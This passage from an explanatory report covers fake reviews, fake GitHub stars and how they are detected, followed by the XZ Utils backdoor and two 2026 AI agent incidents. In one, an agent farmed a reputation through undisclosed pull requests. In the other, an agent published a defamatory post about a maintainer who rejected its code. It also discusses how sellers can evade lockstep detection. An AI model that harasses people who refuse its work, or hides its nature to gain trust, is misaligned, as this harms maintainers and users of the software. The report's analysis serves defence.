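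This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the clustering and the classifier used much of the same information. If both rely on shared reviewers, they will tend to agree whether or not the sellers bought reviews. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school magazine, reports that the search flagged about 1,500 products, but nobody checked these against known buyers of reviews.

The result suggests that the precision figure of 21% could be too low. The two clusters contained about 2,200 products, so the classifier can't have flagged more than about 3,200 products in the whole category, or 5%. In the earlier test, it wrongly flagged 11.9% of competitors. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 7,700 products here. Perhaps it wrongly flags ordinary products less often than close competitors of products known to have bought reviews, since some of those competitors may have had bought reviews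 too. But the classifier may also have been less sensitive on the older data and missed more products with bought reviews.

### Networks that change over time

A new product has few reviews and so few links to measure, which is a serious weakness because its first reviews matter a lot. In *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to address this by tracking how the network changes.

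The program groups the reviews by time period and gives each reviewer and product a suspicion score. One part of the score measures how varied the reviewer's or product's neighbours are, and the other measures whether the network around it repeats the same pattern at different scales. A neural network then learns how much weight to give each neighbour, based on the neighbour's score and how close together in time the two were active.

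The program reached 89.8% accuracy on Amazon data covering 35,593 products. Accuracy was 74.5% for products with fewer than 50 reviews and 81.7% for those with 50 to 200. The results for products with more than 200 reviews are identical to the main results on all four measures, so the 89.8% may apply only to those products.

A program trained on Amazon data was also 82.4% accurate on Yelp without retraining, which suggests that groups of fake reviewers look somewhat alike on different sites. However, Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they decided which reviewers were fake, so these figures are hard to compare with those from the Facebook study. They also removed reviewers with fewer than three reviews, so the test excludes anyone who posts one or two reviews and then abandons the account.

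### Is the pool of paid reviewers small?

He and colleagues argue that network evidence is harder to fake than text or timing. A seller can ask for better writing or spread the reviews over several weeks, but can recruit only from people willing to take part, who are few compared with all of Amazon's customers. To look ordinary, a product would need reviewers who hadn't worked for other cheating sellers, and those are expensive to recruit.

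The numbers roughly support this. The 23 groups had about 370,000 members in total, including the sellers, or fewer if some people belonged to more than one group. The Home & Kitchen data alone contain 6.1 million reviewers.

More recent work suggests that the paid share of reviews is larger than that comparison implies. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to identify 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that had also appeared in the Facebook groups. When they applied the method to Amazon reviews from 2023, about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase were in what looked like a recruitment network.

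Some of those reviews are probably honest, because recruited reviewers also buy things for themselves. The 87% precision applies only to the most suspicious cases, and precision is probably lower further down the list. Still, if one in eight is even roughly right, paid reviewing is a large business that remains easy to see in the network.

AI agents could enlarge the pool of reviewers if they made new ones cheap to add. An operator could run thousands of accounts, give each one different interests and use each for only a few products, so that the products had few reviewers in common.

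Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured how much detection depends on reuse. Their method first looks at a product's ratings without looking at the accounts. For each period *t*, it calculates d_t, which is how far the ratings differ from their usual pattern, minus the difference that chance alone would produce. It then gives each account *u* the score

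S_u = Σ a_{u,t} d_t,

where a_{u,t} is the number of ratings the account gave in that period. An account gets a high score if it keeps turning up when ratings are distorted.

The researchers inserted artificial manipulators into real Amazon review histories. They kept the fake ratings the same but divided them among accounts in different ways. As each account took part in more of the manipulation, the AUC rose from .500, which is no better than guessing, to .797. When accounts weren't reused, the site could still detect that a product's ratings had been distorted, but it couldn't tell which accounts were responsible. Guo and colleagues explicitly say that their method does not cover campaigns with "effectively free disposable identities".

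An Amazon account may be nearly free, since phone verification costs so little, but a verified purchase is not. Someone has to pay for the product with a working payment method and give a delivery address. The seller gets back most of the price, but loses the product, the postage and Amazon's commission. With an AI agent, the operator doesn't have to recruit a person or write the review, but the other costs stay largely the same. Setting up another account with its own card and address also costs more than posting again from an old one, so the operator still has a reason to reuse accounts.

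AI could make a much bigger difference for reviews without a verified purchase. Overgoor and colleagues found that nearly one in five of all five-star reviews belonged to recruitment networks, compared with one in eight verified five-star reviews, so the share among unverified ones must be higher than the overall share. Verification seems to deter some fraud, but the Facebook market shows that it's far from sufficient.

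### AI-written reviews

Text is the easiest evidence for an AI system to change. The text model in the Facebook study was trained on reviews that sellers bought in 2019 and 2020, years before ChatGPT, and reviewers who now use a chatbot would probably choose different words. If text stopped working as a signal, a site would lose the one that wrongly flagged the fewest competitors.

The small experiment in which neither people nor programs could spot machine-written Amazon reviews suggests this has already happened to some extent. Any estimate of how many reviews AI now writes depends on such programs, so it is also uncertain.

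A review is fake if the reviewer didn't have the experience it describes or took money to give a particular rating. Even a perfect detector of AI writing couldn't reliably identify fake reviews, because a real customer might use a chatbot to translate a complaint or fix its grammar, and a paid reviewer can write a few sincere-looking sentences without help. Shared reviewers, payments and purchases are better evidence that a review is fake.

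### What the law forbids

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews has been in force since 21 October 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists what it prohibits. A business may not write, buy or sell reviews, including AI-generated ones, that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or what they experienced. It also may not pay for a review on condition that it is positive or negative, which is what the sellers on Facebook were doing. Other sections cover undisclosed reviews by a company's staff, threats to get bad reviews removed, and the sale of fake followers and views.

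Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088. Revision Legal's *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews* explains that the FTC can go straight to court for these penalties, but only for knowing violations. If a court counted every bought review separately, 20 of them could cost more than $1 million.

The FTC was slow to enforce its Consumer Reviews Rule. Its first public step came on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In the letters, the FTC did not conclude that any company had broken the rule. A 2026 complaint alleges that a company called Premium Home Service created and bought fake reviews, including some from employees and relatives. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that this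 complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule.

The FTC also pursues fake reviews under other laws. In October 2026, it sued GovAssist, Entry and their owner over websites that allegedly imitated the government to sell passport services, and accused them of posting fake praise on the review site Trustpilot and elsewhere. The review rule is not among the three laws that Diaz (2026) lists as the basis for the suit in *Lawsuit Filed Against Two Companies for Alleged Passport Service Scams*. In November, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle allegations that included suppressing negative reviews. The settlement also covers complaints about delivery times and the origin of cotton, and Shein did not admit liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*).

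Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. In the European Union, Directive 2019/2161 prohibits businesses from posting or commissioning fake reviews, and from saying that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check.

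Despite these laws, the market is still active. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers using Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews, and specialised websites that coordinate people or bots. Many of the people involved are outside Canada, which makes it hard for Canadian authorities to punish them. Other countries probably have the same problem.

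Amazon and Facebook are easier for regulators to reach. Osborne wants governments to impose harsher penalties on the people behind review fraud and to require companies like these to look for it. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against it. Amazon earns a commission when a fake review leads to a sale, though it also loses if customers stop believing its ratings.

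## Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub stores code in repositories, which are project folders that anyone can read if the owner makes them public. Users can star a repository because they like it or want to find it again, and GitHub displays the total number of stars. Users don't have to install or run the code first, so stars don't prove that anyone has used it.

Developers use star counts to choose code for their own products, and investors use them to judge start-ups. *Understanding Promotion-as-a-Service on GitHub* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that many software job adverts on a large Chinese recruitment site asked for a minimum number of stars, most often at least 100 on a repository. But star counts correlate only moderately with how much people use the code.

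### How people get fake stars

The simplest way to get fake stars is to buy them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found sellers charging from $0.10 to about $2 a star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. At the lowest price, the 100 stars in those job adverts would cost $10. Several sellers promised delivery within hours.

Other people trade stars in voting rings, which are often made up of real people. GitStar, a Chinese exchange site, publicly lists members who have received stars without giving any in return. People also trade stars in chat groups. The largest group that Du and colleagues found had more than 1,020 members and charged $1.49 to join.

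Companies have also given rewards for stars. The Korean phone company SK Telecom reportedly offered free drinks. GitHub's rules forbid buying or trading stars, or giving rewards for them.

### What StarScout looks for

Hao He and colleagues built a program called StarScout to search all of GitHub for fake stars, and presented their study at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026. They ran StarScout on 326 million stars that users gave between July 2019 and December 2024. It looks for two patterns, which the researchers call signatures.

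An account matches the low-activity signature if it stars one repository, takes at most one other action there on the same day, and is never active again. Many honest users also sign up, star something and lose interest, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless at least 50 of them starred the same repository.

The lockstep signature is a group of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at around the same time. Its definition uses four settings: a minimum number of accounts *n*, a minimum number of repositories *m*, a share ρ and a length of time Δt. A set of accounts *U* and a set of repositories *R* are in lockstep if

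|U| ≥ n and |R| ≥ m,

and if, for every repository *r* in *R*, at least ρn of the accounts in *U* starred *r* within some period of length Δt. Each repository has its own period, so the group can star one in January and another in May.

Suppose *n* and *m* are both 3, ρ is 0.5 and Δt is 30 days. Each repository then needs stars from at least 1.5 accounts, which in practice means two. Three accounts (a, b and c) star three repositories (x, y and z) on these dates:

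| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 January | – | 4 May |
| b | 9 January | 2 March | – |
| c | – | 20 March | 15 May |

No account starred all three repositories, but each repository got two stars within 30 days, so the group is in lockstep. If c had waited until late June to star z, the group would no longer meet the definition.

Three friends could easily produce this pattern by accident, so in practice StarScout looks for at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days.

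### How CopyCatch finds the groups

There are far too many combinations of accounts and repositories to check them all. StarScout uses a shortcut called CopyCatch, which Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, developed to find fake likes on Facebook pages. Applied to stars, it works roughly like this:

1. Start with one repository and one time.
2. Find the accounts that starred the repository around then.
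3. See which other repositories those accounts starred, and set a period for each.
4. Find all the accounts that fit enough of these periods, including new ones.
5. Adjust the periods and swap repositories to fit more stars, and repeat until the group stops changing or a set number of rounds is over.

In the example, a search that starts with repository x in early January finds accounts a and b. Their other stars include y in March and z in May. Account c starred y and z around the same times, so the search adds it to the group even though it never starred x.

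The search can miss groups if it starts in the wrong places, so Facebook started it from many random likes at once and ran it repeatedly.

Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught on Facebook, and all 22 had produced likes by deceit. Only five involved fake accounts. In 13, malicious browser extensions had generated the likes, and the other four involved other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Lockstep behavior is therefore good evidence that someone is coordinating the accounts, but much weaker evidence that their owners know about it. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent likes and blocked the accounts from liking pages for a month.

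### Six million stars, or fewer

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars on 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million of them because the accounts appeared to be starring in lockstep. But the owners of some of those repositories had probably done nothing wrong, because sellers also star famous projects to make their accounts look normal. Du and colleagues bought a star and traced the account it came from, which had also starred projects from Facebook and Alibaba within the same three minutes.

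Hao He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories that had probably run a campaign. A repository had to receive more than 50 suspected stars in one month, and these had to make up over half of its stars that month. Suspected stars also had to exceed 10% of all its stars. This left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars, or roughly 1% of the stars in the data.

Fake star campaigns began to increase in 2022 and surged in 2024. StarScout flagged 3,499 repositories for July 2024, almost 17% of those that gained at least 50 stars that month.

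### Is StarScout right?

The researchers didn't want to fund sellers by buying stars, so they tested StarScout on the Stargazer Ghost Network, a malware operation that other investigators had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the operation's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). These are good results, but an already exposed campaign may be easier to find than most.

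This test doesn't measure false positives. To assess these, the researchers checked how many flagged repositories and accounts no longer existed in January 2025. About 90% of the flagged repositories were gone, compared with 5% of randomly chosen repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. The Stack Overflow study had no comparison group as good as this one.

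Still, a repository's deletion doesn't prove that its stars were fake. GitHub also deletes repositories for malware or copyright violations, and owners can delete their own. Many of the missing repositories had names suggesting pirated software or game cheats, and GitHub might have removed those even if all their stars were real. The 90% figure is strong evidence that StarScout finds bad repositories, but weaker evidence that their stars were fake.

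An account that still exists isn't necessarily honest either. When Du and colleagues checked 28,258 accounts that their program had flagged as suspected star sellers, GitHub had banned only 4.2%. Deletion rates can't show whether GitHub was missing nearly all the sellers or the program was often wrong.

Hao He and colleagues say that StarScout's evidence alone doesn't justify punishing anyone, and that GitHub should combine it with private data such as network addresses. Even if 99% of the flagged repositories had bought stars, more than 180 would be false positives.

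### What the stars achieved

Most of the fake stars seem to have promoted malware. The most common words in the names of the deleted repositories included "bot", "free" and "crack". One repository that the researchers examined before GitHub removed it had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect. It was presented as a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. The contents of most deleted repositories are lost, so the researchers inferred what these repositories were from their names and from similar repositories that survived.

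About 84% of the repositories in these campaigns were active for less than ten days, which may be all the time a malware operator needs. Few reached a wide audience through GitHub itself, and only 78 appeared in the available records of its Trending page.

Of the surviving repositories that the researchers read, 23% were spam or phishing and 17% were AI projects, including start-ups' products. To see whether fake stars attracted real ones, the researchers fitted this model to monthly data:

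r_t = 0.364 r_{t−1} + 0.148 r_{t−2} + 0.097 R_{t−3} + 0.074 f_{t−1} + 0.029 f_{t−2} − 0.045 F_{t−3} + …

Here r_t is the logarithm of the real stars a repository gained in month *t*, and *f* is the same for fake stars. *R* and *F* are the logarithms of the running totals up to three months earlier, and the dots stand for fixed differences between repositories and between months.

According to the model, doubling one month's fake stars is associated with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after. Doubling one month's real stars is associated with 29% more real stars the next month. From the third month on, doubling the running total of fake stars is associated with about 3% fewer real stars. Fake reviews in China's App Store followed a similar pattern, with a brief gain and then a loss.

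The model doesn't prove that fake stars caused either change. Someone who buys stars may be running a weak project that would have faded anyway. The "real" stars are those StarScout didn't flag, so part of the early gain could be bought stars it missed.

Hao He and colleagues conclude that buying stars is ineffective as well as unethical. It probably is ineffective for a project that wants lasting attention. But a job applicant who needs 100 stars, or a founder about to meet an investor, benefits as soon as the stars arrive, and the study's model doesn't measure that benefit.

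### Popular AI projects and false alarms

Sudden popularity can look a lot like fraud. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, examined 808,042 stars on 15 frameworks for building AI agents. They flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account that gave it was no more than seven days old, the account's profile was empty, and the repository got at least 50 stars in the same hour. These criteria flagged 27.7% of the stars on Langflow and 16.8% of those on AutoGPT.

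AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations of it spread on social media. That averages about 155 an hour, so in a typical hour a real fan with an empty profile would have been flagged. Empty profiles aren't very good evidence in any case, because Du and colleagues found that 78% of suspected sellers' accounts had a personal picture, compared with 26% of ordinary accounts.

Enthusiasm explains Langflow's figures less well, because most of its flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. But IBM had announced it was buying Langflow's parent company, which may have brought in newcomers. Sellers' accounts may also have starred the project as cover. Zhang and colleagues stress that they identified unusual stars, not proven fakes.

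They also suggest looking at how many people contribute code for every 1,000 stars. LangChain, another framework, has 41, while AutoGPT has about 9 and Langflow about 5. Contributions are harder to fake than stars, although AI agents can now write them.

### Can sellers avoid lockstep?

Hao He and colleagues argue that sellers' accounts can hardly avoid StarScout's two signatures, "however realistic they are". To deliver quickly, a seller must either use throwaway accounts or reuse the same accounts to star one customer's repository after another.

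Account prices support this argument. Du and colleagues found GitHub accounts for sale at about $2.07 and stars at $0.40, so a seller who bought an account had to sell at least six stars from it to make a profit.

Staying under the limits also makes large orders slow to fill. In an example from Beutel and colleagues, a site catches any 20 accounts that like the same five pages, each page within a single week. An operator with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on the first four pages. After that, only 19 could like any new page in the same week, so an order for 1,000 likes would take about a year. This assumes a simple strategy, and the researchers couldn't work out how much a cleverer one would help.

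But some sellers of Facebook likes worked slowly. For *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues set up 13 empty Facebook pages in March 2014 that asked people not to like them. They advertised five through Facebook and ordered likes for the other eight from four sellers. Three sellers delivered in bursts, within about two hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, spread 621 likes over 15 days, which looked much like the response to Facebook's own adverts. It charged $190 for 1,000 American likes, while the others charged $60 to $95. A month later, only one of its accounts had been terminated, compared with 9 to 44 for each of the others.

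In *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues tested whether a program could distinguish accounts used by sellers of Facebook likes from ordinary accounts by the pages they liked. Precision was only 47% for BoostLikes, compared with 86% to 98% for the other sellers, because the program wrongly flagged 588 of 606 ordinary accounts. The BoostLikes accounts had liked popular pages, such as SpongeBob SquarePants, as ordinary users do.

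Hao He and colleagues cite this result in their review of earlier research, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim about sellers. However, Ikram and colleagues used a general grouping method, not CopyCatch itself. They had no detailed record of when accounts had liked each page, so the program couldn't look for accounts that liked the same pages at around the same time.

Slow delivery alone wouldn't have hidden BoostLikes from a program like StarScout, because 15 days fits inside a 30-day period. How often a seller reuses accounts probably matters more. The typical BoostLikes account had liked 63 pages, while the typical account from the other sellers had liked between 1,200 and 1,800. Accounts that do fewer jobs are less likely to turn up together on ten repositories, but the seller needs more of them, which may explain the higher price. So sellers can probably avoid lockstep if customers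 will pay enough, and StarScout is likely to miss more of the expensive stars than the cheap ones.

StarScout may also miss stars that nobody sold. In the chat groups that Du and colleagues joined, only about 20 to 30 members actively reported giving stars, which is close to StarScout's minimum of 25. Someone who uses their everyday account to give a single star in return for a free drink matches neither signature.

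AI agents could make sellers' accounts more convincing. About 78% of the accounts in the campaigns StarScout detected did almost nothing but give stars. Another 15% also created repositories and uploaded code, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether those accounts belonged to real people. Even if agents gave every account that kind of history, a seller who reused the accounts heavily would still leave the same lockstep pattern.

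## Trust earned by contributing code: XZ Utils and the AI contributors of 2026

Giving a project a star takes one click, but changing its code takes some work, and somebody usually reads the change before accepting it. A record of accepted changes is therefore better evidence of skill and good faith than a star count, and it can also earn an account much stronger privileges.

### How contributors gain rights

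Anyone can copy a public project, improve the code and propose the change to the project's maintainers, the people who run it. On GitHub, such a proposal is called a pull request. A maintainer reads it, may ask for corrections, and then merges it into the project or closes it.

Someone who keeps sending good changes may eventually get write access, also called commit access, which lets them merge code themselves. A few people can also publish releases, the packaged versions that others install. Projects rarely have a fixed threshold like Stack Overflow's 3,000 points. According to *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), maintainers learn whom to trust from past dealings with a contributor and from the contributor's code quality, responses to questions and knowledge of the subject.

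Operating systems include many small open-source components, so an account that can release one of them can put code on the computers of people who have never heard of the project.

### Jia Tan and the tired maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help in the 2000s and was still maintaining the project, unpaid, in 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to trace how an account called Jia Tan took over much of its maintenance.

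Tan's first contribution, on 29 October 2021, was a small file of editor settings. The second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with how the software was built. More followed, and even in hindsight they seem to have been fine. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

In April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's changes weren't being merged, although Collin had already accepted four. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan, who had been helping privately, might take on a bigger role.

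Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing part of the project to someone else. The next day Kumar asked Tan on the public mailing list, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" A week later, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

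The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of these email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data, which suggests that Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets. If so, the operator needed very few fake accounts. The timeline lists seven emails from the two names over two months, far too few for a search for accounts acting in lockstep to detect.

Collin handed over control gradually.

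| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's GitHub organisation |
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the address for bug reports |
| 30 December 2022 | Commit access, at the latest |
| 18 March 2023 | First release under Tan's control |
| 20 March 2023 | Reports from Google's automated bug-finding service |
| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

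The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone approving it. On 24 February 2024, Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. Part of the backdoor was hidden in test files, which people seldom review closely.

Tan still needed Linux distributions to adopt that version, and wrote to people at Fedora and Ubuntu to encourage it. Someone using the name "Hans Jansen", who had contributed one related improvement to XZ in 2023 and otherwise had no presence online, asked Debian to update. Other unknown names turned up in support, as they had in 2022.

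### An engineer notices slow logins

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were slow and used too much processing power. A tool that checks programs for memory errors was also giving odd warnings. He traced the problem to XZ, privately told Debian on 28 March and warned the public the next day. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes that Freund was not a security analyst and called the discovery accidental.

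The backdoored version had been out for 33 days and had reached the development and testing editions of Debian and Fedora, which relatively few people use for important work. If Freund had been less curious, the backdoor could have spread much further.

Tan spent 14 months earning commit access and another 14 before using it for the attack, comparable to the two years Eostrix spent preparing to become a Wikipedia administrator. Both accounts did work that people wanted. Tan's record was mostly real, so nobody caught Tan by looking for a faked one. The supporters with no history look suspicious now, but plenty of honest users write to a project once, from an address they use for nothing else, to complain that it is slow, and an overworked volunteer can't investigate all of them.

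### Kai Gritun

Tan concentrated on one project, whereas an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun spread its work across dozens. Its GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026. Within two weeks the agent had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to Gooding's post for the security company Socket, *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*. Maintainers merged several, including changes to Nx, a tool for building software, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of rules for checking code.

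The GitHub profile didn't identify Kai Gritun as an AI agent. Socket found out because the agent emailed one of its developers, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, which began "I'm an autonomous AI agent". The agent cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", an open-source platform for running personal AI agents, and offered to contribute to other important projects. Kai Gritun also advertised paid help setting up OpenClaw.

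Socket interprets the agent's behavior as "reputation farming", or deliberately generating activity to look trustworthy. The company warned that such agents could create the conditions for supply-chain attacks, which, like the XZ backdoor, reach victims through software they depend on. Socket sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the more alarming interpretation.

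The same facts also fit an operator who wanted customers for a small consulting business and used merged changes as advertising, as human freelancers do. The email is some evidence for this, since an operator planning a secret attack would have little reason to announce that the account was an AI. But even an honest business would have built up a record that a later owner of the account could misuse.

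The case shows that an undisclosed agent could get code into widely used projects within two weeks, but not that it could get commit access that quickly. An accepted change shows only that a maintainer liked that change, and Collin had worked with Tan for many months before handing over any rights.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. As he explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, matplotlib requires a human who can show they understand the change. The maintainers had also reserved this task for newcomers to learn on.

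On 11 February a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh appeared on the agent's blog. It accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and mixed details from his past contributions and personal life with falsehoods. The agent then linked to it on the closed pull request. "Judge the code, not the coder," the agent wrote in a comment quoted in The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

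The agent's account soon apologized in *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), admitting that its response had been "personal and unfair" and promising to read projects' policies before contributing. It 
continued to submit code to other projects.

People immediately doubted that the agent had acted alone. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it. GitHub's records show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. The Shamblog treats this as good evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence about who had the idea for the attack, because an operator could have sent a single instruction at any point.

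The operator came forward anonymously several days later and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog about its work. When it reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said they had responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". They never explained why they kept it running for six days after the attack.

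The operator also published the agent's personality file, which The Shamblog reproduces. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", told it to have strong opinions and included the line "Don't stand down". It also told the agent not to be nasty or leak private information, and it didn't mention attacking anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared.

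Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. These odds seem reasonable, though the main witness is the operator, who is anonymous and had an obvious motive to play down their part. The operator's statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", presumably a typo for "I did not tell it what to say".

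Shambaugh argues that reputation keeps people honest because others know whom to blame, whereas an agent can change its name or run many copies of itself. This is the same problem as with free pseudonyms. GitHub holds the holder of an automated account responsible for the account's actions but, according to The Register, doesn't specify whether that person must be reachable. The agent's account became inactive, and its operator remained anonymous.

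The attack failed to get the code merged, but about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In 2022, Collin's critics pressured him with seven short emails. Agents could make that kind of pressure easier to apply, and a volunteer with less support than Shambaugh might give in.

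### Limits on pull requests

The more ordinary problem for most maintainers in 2026 was the number of contributions. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Much of that growth was presumably useful, since these requests were accepted, but maintainers also had to read the ones they didn't merge.

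Contributing to a project by mailing list used to take enough effort to put off people who weren't serious. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* argues that AI has removed this filter, because "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." The company gave maintainers several new controls during the year:

- In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has already added.
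- In June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in one repository at a time. Maintainers can exempt people they trust.
- In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) extended the cap to all of an organisation's repositories at once.

The drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue went further and stopped accepting outside pull requests. Their maintainers now prefer to have their own agents write the changes (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). This keeps out unwanted code but removes the usual way for a stranger to earn trust.

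### Disclosure rules and bans on agents

Projects also began writing down which AI contributions they would accept. For the study *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched 2,000 of GitHub's most popular repositories and found AI policies in 245, about 12%. They added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, bringing the total to 281.

About 83% of these policies permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 15% forbid it. Roughly two-thirds require a human to review, understand or test the work, and 49% require contributors to disclose that they used AI.

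Explicit bans on autonomous agents make up 13.8% of the 188 countermeasures in the study, or about 26, and appear in fewer than one policy in ten. The researchers still conclude that projects largely forbid such agents. An agent working alone would also break any rule that requires a human to understand the code. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction for such agents to remove the project from their list of targets.

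Disclosure rules vary so much between projects that an honest contributor could easily break one by accident. RustPython asks for a line beginning "Assisted-by" and rejects the "Co-authored-by" line that some coding agents add automatically. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reports that the ClickHouse database project requires no disclosure and compares AI to a keyboard.

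Disclosing that AI wrote a change can also count against the contributor. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they were to accept changes that had passed the same automated tests. For rewrites that shouldn't alter what a program does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The true difference may be smaller, because the survey always asked about AI second and mentioned a human explanation only in that question. Still, a contributor who expects this reaction has a reason not to disclose, and an operator like Kai Gritun's can leave the profile blank.

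### Vouching for newcomers

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, wrote *Vouch* (2026), software that lets a project keep a public list of accounts its maintainers have vouched for or denounced. Maintainers can add someone by writing "vouch" or "denounce" in a comment. The software can automatically close pull requests from anyone they haven't vouched for. Each project sets its own standards and can rely on other projects' lists. Hashimoto labels the system experimental.

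Vouch avoids the worst weakness that Douceur found in vouching, which is that attackers who have been accepted can admit any number of others. In the standard setup, only people who already have a role in the project can vouch, so a sockpuppet that has merely been vouched for can't admit more. Vouch would also slow down an agent like Kai Gritun, which would have to persuade someone at nearly every one of 95 projects to vouch for it.

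Sharing lists weakens this protection, because one careless project could admit an account to all the projects that rely on its list. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* already combines the public lists into a single score. Vouches from repositories with many stars count for more, which would give people another reason to buy fake stars. Its developer plans to let projects use the score to approve contributors automatically.

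Vouch wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan. Collin knew Tan's work better than anyone and would surely have vouched for it.

### Do these measures work?

There's little direct evidence so far on whether the policies reduce bad contributions or drive away good ones. Hora and colleagues describe what the policies contain but don't measure these effects. The policies are also very new. Of the 92 dedicated policy files the researchers tracked, 84 dated from 2026.

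GitHub quotes maintainers who like the caps. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said a cap made the team want to review pull requests again, and Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said a cap kept outside contributions manageable. These accounts are believable, but GitHub chose them to promote its own feature and gives no before-and-after figures.

Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, so even a cap of one per repository would have blocked at most eight. GitHub acknowledges that its caps do not address accounts that spread their activity across hundreds of repositories, and says it is exploring controls that would.

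GitHub also plans to exempt some people from the caps automatically, based on a merged pull request, the age of their account or membership of an organisation. That would spare maintainers some work. But by late 2022 Jia Tan had accepted changes, membership of the project's organisation and an account at least a year old. An AI agent could get a pull request merged by making one good fix, and could meet an account age requirement by waiting.

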